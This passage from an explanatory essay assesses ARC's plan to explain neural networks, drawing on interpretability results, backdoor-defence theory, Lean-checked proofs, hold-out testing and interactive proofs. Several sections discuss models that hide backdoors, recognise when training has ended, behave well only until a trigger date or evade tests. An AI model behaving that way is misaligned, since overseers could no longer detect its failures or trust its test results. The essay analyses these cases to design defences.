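They come closer to really disagreeing about luck. A search that tries a million random programs can find one with a property that appears by chance once in a million, and there may be no further reason why that program has it. The no-coincidence principle covers only coincidences too unlikely for the search to have found by luck. Neyman discusses a training algorithm that simply tests random candidates until it finds an extreme one. An explaining algorithm that observed the search could record that the result was a lucky find,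 and the estimator would have to accept that without checking it. This may be enough for an accurate prediction, but it doesn't explain how the program works. For programs found by pure brute-force search, ARC's standard may be easier to meet than premise 3, which requires an explanation of each learned part.

### Facts that come from the data

Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 after becoming very sceptical of its plan, and later set out his objections in a series of posts. He doubts that all surprising mathematical facts have explanations, but accepts that they may. His main worry is about facts that a network learns from the world. The full explanation of why GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" involves American elections and everything that led up to them, none of which is in the network. An explanation of GPT-2 therefore has to treat the connection as a brute fact about the training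 data.

If some facts can be accepted as brute facts, without explanation, someone has to decide which ones. If "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" can be one of them, the explanation is useless for safety, because it would fit a deceptive model equally well. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts should qualify.

He also worried about how to direct the search for explanations. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An explanation that derives both from gravity looks better than one that lists them separately, so a search that rewards better explanations might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used. Explaining a model could then take far more compute than training it, and the compute might run out before the search reached any deceptive behaviour. ARC planned to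 divide the effort according to how much each behaviour mattered, but Matolcsi knew of no workable way to do so. He put the chance that the full plan would succeed at about zero.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its position on both points. It used to think it might have to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Now it aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. Given a chess program and its opponent, an estimator should be able to estimate how much losing the queen lowers the program's chance of winning more accurately than one could by playing out a set of games with the same computing time. The only facts ARC still takes as given are those about data from an unknown source.

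ARC would prefer the simplest set of those facts from which it can derive the network's behaviour. A few parameters can record that "Obama" follows "Barack". The statement that a certain model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not produce it as a starting point. Christiano also thinks that ARC no longer needs to divide up the work of explaining. It would learn one explanation, roughly as large as the network, that covers all the learned structure, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by running for longer.

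This reply makes the plan clearer but also more ambitious. If ARC fails to explain a network that sorts numbers or plays chess against a known opponent, it can no longer attribute the gap to a fact about the world. The separation between facts and computation is also untested. ARC has put off that work until it can explain networks in purely computational settings, and Christiano acknowledges that real work remains there.

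### The odds

Christiano thinks the first bet is very likely to be right, but he puts the second, on how much work explaining takes, at "less than 50-50". By his estimate, then, premise 2 is more likely to be true than false, at least for neural networks. His main reason for hope is the history of mathematics, in which people have found and explained thousands of interesting phenomena by hand. The comparison may make the conjecture look stronger than it is, since a phenomenon that nobody could explain might have attracted less attention and left less of a record. It is also weak evidence about scale, because the gap between finding and explaining could be small for a theorem about primes and enormous for a network with a trillion parameters.

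He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. These goals are to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, to extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions about a model's behaviour that sampling cannot answer. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months.

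## Explaining a network after training or during it

A few trained networks do have explanations. The best known is a small transformer that adds whole numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours, where 50 + 80 gives 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it by gradient descent on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The finished network, which has a little over 200,000 weights, was right on nearly all the others. Nanda and colleagues then worked out its method, which nobody had programmed:

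1. The network turns each input a into the cosine and sine of an angle wa, for five different values of w. Each w is 2πk/113, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52.
2. It combines the two inputs using the school identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching one for sines. This adds the two angles.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)) for each w and adds up the five results.

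When c is the right answer, every cosine is 1 and the total is 5. With a single wave, some wrong answers would score 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. With five waves of equal strength, no wrong answer scores above 2.6. This argument covers every pair of inputs without running the network on any of them.

The argument is about an ideal algorithm, so Nanda and colleagues had to show that the network carries it out. The five waves account for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Deleting them reduced the network's performance to chance, while deleting everything else slightly improved it. When the researchers replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in its main layer with simple formulas, its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose by only 3%. But these checks used all 12,769 possible pairs, and nobody could test a language model on every possible input. The analysis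 also took a lot of manual work.

Some of that work applies to other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same kind of waves and identities in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that different architectures and training settings led to different mechanisms. Simple networks without attention used about half as many waves as there are numbers, which would be 56 on a 113-hour clock.

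### From an explanation to a proof

A good explanation should help someone guarantee how a network will behave. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks are right 99.92% of the time on average, and all work in much the same way. Attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input contributes, gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower number, so a 60 gets more than 200,000 times as much weight as a 50. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output.

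There are only 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. That is a proof of the network's accuracy, but a long one. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies, most of which use the explanation to avoid trying every input, and also tested the approach on 604 further models. Four of the strategies illustrate the tradeoff:

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
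|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 10^14 | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the whole explanation, with a cruder limit on one leftover error | about 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof relies on the network's output being the sum of a few separate paths through it, which means that if the network is right on certain simple sequences, it must be right on the more varied ones too. This proof takes about four million times less computation than trying every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

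Shorter proofs required more understanding. Where Gross and colleagues could not shorten a proof, they usually also had no explanation for the corresponding part of the network. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher for networks that followed the simple pattern more closely.

The shortest proofs guarantee so little because no network matches its explanation exactly. Each part deviates slightly, with no apparent structure, and a proof has to allow for the worst combination of these deviations. Suppose there are 100 errors of size 0.01, each as likely to be positive as negative. Their sum is typically about 0.1, but in the worst case it is 1. In the transformers, the worst case for one important component was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. They suggest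 arguing about the typical case instead, as ARC does.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations, since a better explanation should give a higher guarantee from a shorter proof. For premise 2, though, the operation counts cover only checking a proof and omit the most important work, which is studying the networks and devising the strategies. The experiment shows that an explanation can be short and useful, but not that it is easy to find.

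### Stuck at 432 parameters

A network's size doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is to explain. The networks in ARC's AlgZoo collection have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less understands has 32 parameters, and one with 432 remains unexplained despite a substantial effort.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has ten parameters. It reads two numbers, x0 and x1, and reports which one is second-largest, meaning the smaller of the two. From the weights, ARC showed that the network in effect compares a0 × x0 with a1 × x1, where the positive coefficients a0 and a1 depend on the signs and relative sizes of the inputs. In the cases that matter most, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2^11. The network therefore fails only when the two numbers are almost the same, which gives an error rate of

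1/(2π × 2^11) ≈ 1 in 13,000.

The measured rate is very close to this. ARC needed a few arithmetic operations, whereas estimating the rate from random inputs would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also tests whether an explanation is complete, using a method it calls surprise accounting. Each check that was equally likely to come out either way adds one bit of surprise. For this network, checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, comparing coefficients in four regions adds 4, and finding them nearly equal in two others adds about 22, for a total of 40. An explanation is complete if its total is no more than the amount of selection that went into finding the network. Choosing the best of 1,000 random candidates, for instance, is about ten bits of selection. ARC thinks training plausibly supplied 40 bits here, because it had to make the coefficients almost equal.

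The 432-parameter network finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. ARC has worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons do. For example, one tracks the largest number up to the previous step, and another compares the latest number with the largest so far. Using the same idea, ARC built a network by hand that has 22 hidden neurons and is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to parts of the handmade one.

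ARC can describe a good way to do the task, and part of what the network does, but it cannot derive the 95.3% figure from the weights as efficiently as by running the network on random inputs. ARC would consider a method that could do this a major breakthrough. The modular-addition network is hundreds of times larger, but its task has an exact symmetry, which makes it possible to do the task with a few clean waves. Nanda and colleagues also set themselves an easier standard, because they could measure how well their explanation fitted on every input.

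### Searching for the parts that matter

People did most of this work by hand, but explaining large networks would require automating it. A natural approach is to search for a small subnetwork, a set of neurons that produces a given behaviour by itself. Interpretability researchers call this a circuit, although it consists of neurons instead of logic gates. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how much computation such searches need in multilayer perceptrons. In the table, "hard" means that an efficient method for all networks would imply P = NP.

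| Task | On known inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a subnetwork of limited size that gives the same output by itself | Hard | Hard |
| Find a limited set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| Find a limited set of neurons whose activity, copied from one input, gives other inputs the same output | Hard | Hard |
| Find a subnetwork that gives the same output, with one neuron that it cannot do without | Efficient | Open |
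| Find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Efficient | Open |

The hard tasks stay hard even if the network is shallow or a subnetwork somewhat larger than the smallest is acceptable. If 20 of 1,000 neurons are enough to produce a behaviour, there are about 3 × 10^41 sets of that size to consider.

The fourth task is much easier because the subnetwork may contain any number of useless neurons. A computer can switch off neurons one at a time until the output changes, then switch the last one back on. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method works roughly this way. They think this explains why such methods often return subnetworks that are larger than necessary, or that match the full network in tests but not on other inputs.

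These results apply to the worst case, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Even so, the results give only limited support to premise 2. An explanation in ARC's sense doesn't have to identify the smallest subnetwork, and it may be as large as the network itself. Premise 2 also compares how hard it is to explain a network with how hard it is to find it, and a network that is extremely hard to analyse might have been just as hard to find.

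In some cases, explaining a trained network provably takes little computation. Distillation replaces a complicated model with a simpler one that behaves almost identically. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) compares the computation needed for this with the computation needed to learn the simple model from data. Researchers conjecture that learning a function that depends on only k of d input bits takes about d^k steps from noisy examples, but extracting it from a network that already computes it takes a number of steps polynomial in d and 2^k.

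Parity shows the difference clearly. Suppose a network has learned the parity of 10 unknown bits out of 50, after a search among about 10^10 possible sets of bits. Someone who has the network can run it on any input, flip each of the 50 bits in turn, and note which flips change the output. This identifies all ten bits in 51 runs. If the network occasionally makes mistakes, repeating the test from a few other starting inputs corrects for them. Premise 2 is therefore far from true for such functions.

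The method for parity uses only the network's outputs. Boix-Adserà's main result uses the activity of the network's neurons to find a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input bits. Finding a small tree from the outputs alone is NP-hard in general. His method assumes that for each partial path through the tree, such as "bit 7 is 1 and bit 30 is 0", a weighted sum of the neurons' activity shows whether the input satisfies it. The method can then build the paths one question at a time, keeping those for which such a sum exists.

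With 100 input bits, there are about 2.4 billion possible paths of five questions. If only the tree's own paths pass the test, about 6,000 tests are enough. The network's internal activity plays the same role as the worked steps that made parity easy to learn. In experiments, Boix-Adserà extracted trees from previously hard-to-read networks, though he had trained those networks on decision trees.

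Many networks do not compute anything close to a small tree, and nobody knows of a simple class of programs that would capture a language model. Distillation also guarantees agreement only on typical inputs, so the tree does not explain the network's behaviour on rare ones. This is a problem if the developer keeps using the network, but may not be if the tree replaces it.

### When the weights reveal nothing

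Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves exactly as before, but its code reveals nothing useful beyond that behaviour. More precisely, if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can distinguish their rewritten versions. According to Mike Winer of ARC, most cryptographers believe such a procedure exists.

If an obfuscator can rewrite programs so that no efficient test can tell apart two that had the same size and behavior, then no efficient method can recover the reasoning behind every possible set of finished weights. Suppose one program works out whether an honest forecast would serve its goal, always concludes that it would, and gives the forecast. A second program of the same size gives the same forecast without considering any goal. Only the explanation of the first program should mention a goal. A method that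 still explained both programs correctly after they had been obfuscated would be an efficient test for telling them apart, which the definition of the obfuscator rules out.

This limit applies to explaining all possible weights. Obfuscation is an elaborate, deliberate procedure, and there is no obvious reason gradient descent would carry it out by accident. But ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case, so it cannot assume that trained weights are readable.

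A related question is whether someone can detect hidden behaviour without a full explanation. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, note that, in theory, it is possible to hide behaviour in a model so that no efficient inspection of the finished model reveals it. They therefore give the defender an easier task, which is to recognise a bad input when it arrives. They define the task as a game:

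1. An attacker chooses a function f from a known class, along with a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects one input, the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger but agree with f on all but a tiny fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input, or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

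If the class is efficiently learnable, the defender can win by running the function on random inputs, learning a predictor from the results, and comparing its prediction for the suspicious input with the function's actual output. f* differs from f so rarely that the random inputs probably include none of the altered ones, so the predictor will match f. For instance, if ε is one in 100 million and the defender uses 100,000 examples, the chance of including an altered input is at most 0.1%.

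The reverse does not hold, since some classes are efficient to defend but not to learn. Decision trees with uniformly random inputs are a natural example where defence is faster than learning, because the defender only has to run the tree once. A random input usually satisfies only a few conditions before it reaches an answer. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, the chance that it satisfies more than 20 is below 0.1%. If f* is a tree that differs from f on fewer than one in 2^50 inputs, the trigger will almost certainly satisfy at least 30 conditions in f*, so the defender can recognise it by counting them.

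This defence relies on how the tree works, and it takes far less computation than finding the tree. Christiano and colleagues also prove that if obfuscation and a suitable kind of pseudorandom function exist, no efficient defender can protect the class of all small circuits. Detection can therefore be easier than learning, but it is not always feasible for someone who sees only the finished program.

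### ARC's plan to follow the training run

Obfuscation hides a program's structure from people who see only the finished code, but not from someone who watched the programmer write it. ARC hopes to get around the problem by following a network throughout its training. Winer describes the plan as a pipeline:

1. Monitor training and detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Convert that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator, which predicts the network's behaviour without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones.
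3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the network will meet, and estimate how often it will fail catastrophically.
4. Train the network to make that estimate acceptably small.

If this works, developers will not have to wait for a catastrophe to appear in tests. But the fourth step makes the third much harder. Training against an estimate rewards anything that lowers it, including changes that exploit a mistake in the estimator without reducing the danger. The estimator therefore has to be accurate even for networks that training has pushed towards the cases it gets wrong.

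The form of the advice is also unsettled. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, so it has a very short description. This description is little help in answering questions about the network, because using it means repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests the advice might be a series of programs that reproduce the network, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

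The stepwise claim, that each small change to the model needs no larger a change to its explanation, is meant to keep the computation required by ARC's plan comparable to that required by training. Suppose that local search improves a model in 1,000 steps of 20 bits each. Finding each improvement by random trials takes about 2^20 attempts, or about a billion for the whole search. If the claim is right, finding all the updates to the explanation also takes about a billion attempts. Someone who started only after training might have to find a 20,000-bit explanation all at once, from about 10^6,020 candidates.

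Checking each part before going on to the next shortens the search, as it does with the worked steps for parity. In 2022, Christiano had no strong argument that finding explanations is always tractable.

### A sudden drop in the loss

A network that suddenly starts to work might seem to refute the stepwise claim, because its explanation would apparently have to change just as suddenly. The modular-addition network provides a test. Its loss on new pairs stayed high for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) and then fell sharply. Nanda and colleagues divide its training into three phases:

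- Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs.
- From then until about epoch 9,400, the loss on both old and new pairs was nearly flat, while the network gradually built up the five waves.
- From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, it shed the memorised answers, and the loss on new pairs dropped.

The researchers could see the middle phase by removing everything except the five waves from the network's output and measuring the loss again. This restricted loss began to fall well before the ordinary one. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, drove the change because the waves solve the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs. So the ordinary loss dropped after the network had learned the general method, and the weights had been changing gradually all along. This fits the stepwise claim, as does the hidden progress in networks that learn parity.

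The fit is incomplete, however, because Nanda and colleagues chose the five waves by looking at the finished network. Someone following the run at epoch 2,000 would not have known which faint patterns would last. Nanda and colleagues also had no general way to predict when the drop would come.

Once someone knows that the network adds by rotating around circles, recording a new wave is a small update to the explanation, since naming one of 56 possible frequencies takes about six bits. But the explanation first has to include the idea of rotation. Early in training, a list of memorised answers may describe the network better than any formula, and later the formula is better. If the switch has to happen all at once, the explanation changes a lot at a moment when the network changes only slightly. ARC could avoid this if there is a gradual path between the two accounts, or if its language for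 explanations already includes the trigonometry. Nobody has shown that either is true in general.

### A step kept because it scored well

Another kind of step is difficult even when the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a learner tries 1,000 random changes to a program and keeps the one with the best score. If the winning change helped only by luck, that can be the explanation, as it can for a whole program found by luck. Surprise accounting allows this because choosing one change from 1,000 involves about ten bits of selection, and the explanation attributes no more than ten bits to luck.

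Over 10,000 such steps, the allowance grows to 100,000 bits. The resulting explanation might be mostly a record of lucky finds, and so fall short of what premise 3 requires.

Updates that each look like luck may also add up to something important. Over thousands of updates, a network could develop a way to recognise that training has ended, with each update kept because it raised the score slightly. A step-by-step record might list all these improvements without identifying the mechanism. ARC's standard offers some protection, because an estimator that misses the mechanism should give wrong answers to questions that depend on it. But if the mechanism acts only on very rare inputs, most questions will not depend on it, so there may be little to guide the search for a better explanation towards it.

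ARC has not yet demonstrated the pipeline on a network whose learned structure it fully understands. The plan needs the stepwise claim and also a mathematical definition of good and bad outcomes, which Winer considers the most neglected part of ARC's work. A good first test would be to follow the modular-addition network through training from its random starting weights, without using knowledge of the five waves, and predict its accuracy at each stage with less computation than running it would take. Researchers already know what the finished network does, so they could check whether the method had found it.

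## Checking results without explaining how they were found

Assurance about an AI system can mean several things, and some of them do not require explaining what the system has learned. Premise 3, however, is that assurance requires explaining each learned part, which implies that developers need the full explanation ARC plans to produce.

Suppose a network computes greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so for 84 and 30 it is 6. A user might want to verify four different things about the network:

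| What to verify | Question about the network | Without an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | Is 6 correct for 84 and 30? | Possible if the answer has a certificate |
| Average accuracy | How often is it right on typical pairs? | Possible by testing it on new pairs |
| Behaviour on rare inputs | Does it go badly wrong on some unusual pair? | Mostly limited to checking each output before anyone uses it |
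| Reasons for its behaviour | Does it follow a general method or a set of tricks? | Impossible |

The reasons behind a program's outputs matter mainly for predicting its behaviour. Two programs that give the same output on every input affect their users in the same way, however they work inside, at least until somebody retrains or modifies them. But nobody can try every input, and people can use an explanation to predict what a program will do on the inputs they have not tried. Premise 3 is therefore strongest where rare failures matter and nobody can check the outputs.

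### Answers with certificates

A certificate is extra information that lets a checker confirm a claim far faster than finding the answer would take. For greatest common divisors, two multipliers are enough. The certificate for 84 and 30 consists of −1 and 3, and the check has two parts:

1. Since 84 = 14 × 6 and 30 = 5 × 6, the number 6 divides both.
2. Since (−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6, any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

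This argument is equally good whether the 6 came from a textbook method, an opaque network or a lucky guess.

Mathematical proofs are certificates too. The largest recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, which is about 17 million lines of Lean. A relatively small program called the kernel checks every step.

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, on four grounds:

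- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The code proves that exact statement, according to two independent tools.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the proof.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that further checks at the University of Waterloo found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude. Six checkers accepted it after a five-hour run.

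The checks would be just as conclusive if Claude had typed the proof at random, so they give no information about how Claude searched, whether it has aims of its own, or whether its next answer will be right.

A proof checked in Lean can make mathematicians sure that the Riemann Hypothesis is true long before any of them can explain why. Alpöge published no readable version of the proof. Rubinstein's guide to it, a 265-page draft written with the help of several AI systems, still leaves thirteen of the necessary steps as unproved hypotheses. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

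### What the checker has to get right

A certificate proves only its formal statement, which may differ from the intended one. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, since the proof would pass every check.

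In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. Some statements are also very long. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib.

The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1. An AI system had helped write the proof. As de Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, the proof was invalid, but one bug let it past Lean's kernel and another let it past a slightly outdated independent checker. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a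 bug report.

They then added checkers that come with proofs of their own. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. Claude also proved that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction, as long as the set theory used in the proof is consistent. A bug in the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still cause an error, so there is also a translation into another programming language. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner (2026), the engineer who supervised the work, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

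A formal proof can also be correct when the informal explanation that accompanies it is wrong, so checking the proof does not confirm the explanation. AI systems often translate a written argument into Lean, and they may change the argument to make the Lean version compile. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof.

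Premise 3 is therefore too strong for answers with certificates. People need to understand the statement and the checker, but not the program that found the proof.

### Testing on new examples

Average accuracy needs even less. By the same calculation as for PAC learning, a program that fails on a share of at least ε of all inputs passes m independent random trials with probability at most e^(−εm). This is no more than δ when

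m = ln(1/δ)/ε.

If the program passes at least ln(1/δ)/ε trials without a failure, a tester can say with confidence 1 − δ that its failure rate is below ε. This is called a hold-out test because the tester holds the examples back until training is over. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 461 trials, and showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about 4.6 million.

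The formula for learning has an extra term, ln |H|, where |H| is the number of candidate programs. The hold-out test does not need this term because the learner chooses a program before the tester draws the examples. Finding a 128-bit key might take 2^128 attempts, but 461 examples are enough to test the resulting program. The test works equally well for opaque and transparent programs.

If developers keep testing models until one passes, the testing becomes part of the search, and each test needs more trials. Suppose they train 100 models, each with a failure rate of exactly one in a million, and give each model a fresh test of 4.6 million trials. Each model has a 1% chance of passing without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. To keep that chance at 1%, they would need about 9.2 million trials per model.

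### Failures that the test misses

A test that finds no failures gives little evidence about failures much rarer than the rate it was designed to detect. If a system fails once in a billion uses, 4.6 million trials have less than a 0.5% chance of revealing a failure. With a billion uses a day, the system would fail about once a day. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion would take about 4.6 billion trials without a failure, which is one reason ARC hopes to estimate such rates without sampling.

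Like the PAC guarantee, the test covers only inputs from the distribution that supplied the examples. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. By the formula, this gives 63% confidence that the car needs intervention less than once in a million miles. But if other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the test miles no longer represent the traffic the car drives in.

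People may also search for inputs that cause failures, and good average results on typical requests don't protect against this. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

The most serious case for premise 3 is a program that can distinguish a test from real use. A program that behaves well until a certain date will pass any number of trials before that date. More trials do not help, because none is a random draw from the situations that matter.

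Developers can partly avoid this problem by secretly grading a random sample of real uses. The program then cannot distinguish the answers that will be graded from the rest, and the sample reflects what people actually ask. But someone has to be able to judge the answers, and any failure the grading finds has already happened in real use. Finding failures afterwards is acceptable for a system that recommends films, but not for one that could cause a disaster with a single action.

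A proof can cover rare inputs, but only if somebody can prove something about the program. In *Lean*, a March 2026 talk, de Moura reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used data-compression library, in Lean and then proved the code correct. It proved that decompressing compressed data always gives back the original, for any file smaller than about a gigabyte. No test could cover all those files. The proof explains the new code, since it derives the code's behaviour from its text, but it does not explain the AI that wrote the code. A developer who needs a reliable sorting program could likewise ask an opaque AI for ordinary code and a proof, instead of training a network to sort.

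### Verifying a model that someone else trained

A hold-out test measures how often a program is right, but not whether a better program exists. In his slides for *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) imagines a company that offers a model with 80% accuracy for a million dollars. The buyer can confirm the 80% with a modest number of examples, but can't tell from this test whether the labels are so noisy that 80% is the best anyone could achieve, or whether the company did a poor job on a task where 95% is possible.

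Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, ask whether the buyer can find out without repeating the training. They use an interactive proof, in which a weaker verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Questioning the prover can make it possible to check a claim that a statement alone would not prove. For example, a colour-blind person can check a friend's claim that two balls have different colours by secretly choosing at random whether to swap them, then asking the friend if they were swapped. A friend who sees no difference has to guess, with less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row.

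In the protocol for learning, the seller is the prover and the buyer is the verifier. It has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- An honest seller can convince the buyer to accept a program whose error is at most ε above the lowest error in the class.
- No dishonest seller, even one with unlimited computing power, can get the buyer to accept a worse program.

If some program in the class makes no errors, a hold-out test is enough. Otherwise the seller has to show that every program in the class makes at least a certain number of errors. Goldwasser and colleagues do this with a certificate of loss. Suppose the class consists of thresholds, which output 0 for measurements below some cut-off and 1 for the rest. The seller claims that 10% of all examples have a measurement below 40 and the label 1, and that another 10% have a measurement above 60 and the label 0. If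 a program's cut-off is below 40, it is wrong about every example in the second group. If the cut-off is 40 or higher, it is wrong about every example in the first. Every threshold therefore has an error of at least 10%, and the buyer can check the two percentages with a small sample.

For rules made of d thresholds side by side, learning takes a number of examples proportional to d, but checking takes only about √d. With d = 10,000, learning takes 10,000 examples and checking takes 100, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Checking takes fewer because repeated values appear even in small samples. In a group of 23 people, for example, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. Similarly, repeats appear in a sample of about √k items from k equally likely values, and they appear sooner if the data are more concentrated than the seller claims. The buyer can use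 these repeats to test the seller's description of the data without learning the whole distribution.

Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol for these rules allows an error up to twice the lowest possible, plus ε. Shafer gives a later version without the factor of two. He and Saachi Mutreja also proved that, for every class, the buyer needs at least about √d examples, where d now measures the richness of the class. For some classes, including one that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, checking takes about as many examples as learning.

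The protocol can also replace data that is hard to get with data that is easier to get. Learning parity functions from random examples seems to be very hard when some labels are wrong, but it is easy for a learner that can ask for the label of any input. Goldwasser and colleagues let the seller ask for labels, while the buyer sees only random examples. The buyer runs a learning algorithm that chooses inputs, and gets their labels from the seller. The buyer arranges some of the requests so that it already knows the answers from the random examples. The seller cannot tell which ones, so a dishonest seller is likely to get caught. The method covers all functions that are sums of a limited number of parities. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) extends this line of work to more classes of Boolean functions.

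These results support using opaque programs when average accuracy is what matters. The buyer does not need to know how the seller trained the model. But the guarantee is only an average over one distribution, so a model that responds dangerously to one input in a trillion could pass.

### Models that prove their own answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to prove individual answers correct instead of the whole model. The model gives an answer and then has to convince a verifier that the answer is correct. A person writes the verifier and proves that, on every input, it rejects wrong answers with high probability, no matter how powerful the prover is. The model's ability to prove its correct answers holds only on average across inputs, because training may leave it unable to do so for some of them.

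In one test of this idea, researchers trained transformers with 6.3 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and to output the two multipliers that certify each answer.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
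| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The verifier in this experiment never accepts a wrong divisor. With the last model, a user gets a proven answer 96% of the time. In the other 4% of cases, the verifier rejects the output, even though the answer is correct in more than half of them.

The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding greatest common divisors. The models also proved answers for pairs of numbers that need more steps than the training examples showed, so they were doing more than repeating steps they had seen. We can trust an answer that passes the check without knowing what else the models were doing.

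This is the best case for opaque search, because it protects users on rare inputs as well as typical ones. But each task needs its own verifier, and Amit and colleagues had to train a separate model for each task. Many tasks have no known verifier. For example, no short calculation confirms that an economic policy will work or that medical advice is sound.

If a person or a trained model does the checking instead, the mathematical guarantee may no longer apply. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. Debate is a kind of interactive proof whose judge may not meet that standard.

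### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to extend this kind of checking to actions in the physical world. Their name for the approach is guaranteed safe AI, and it has three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
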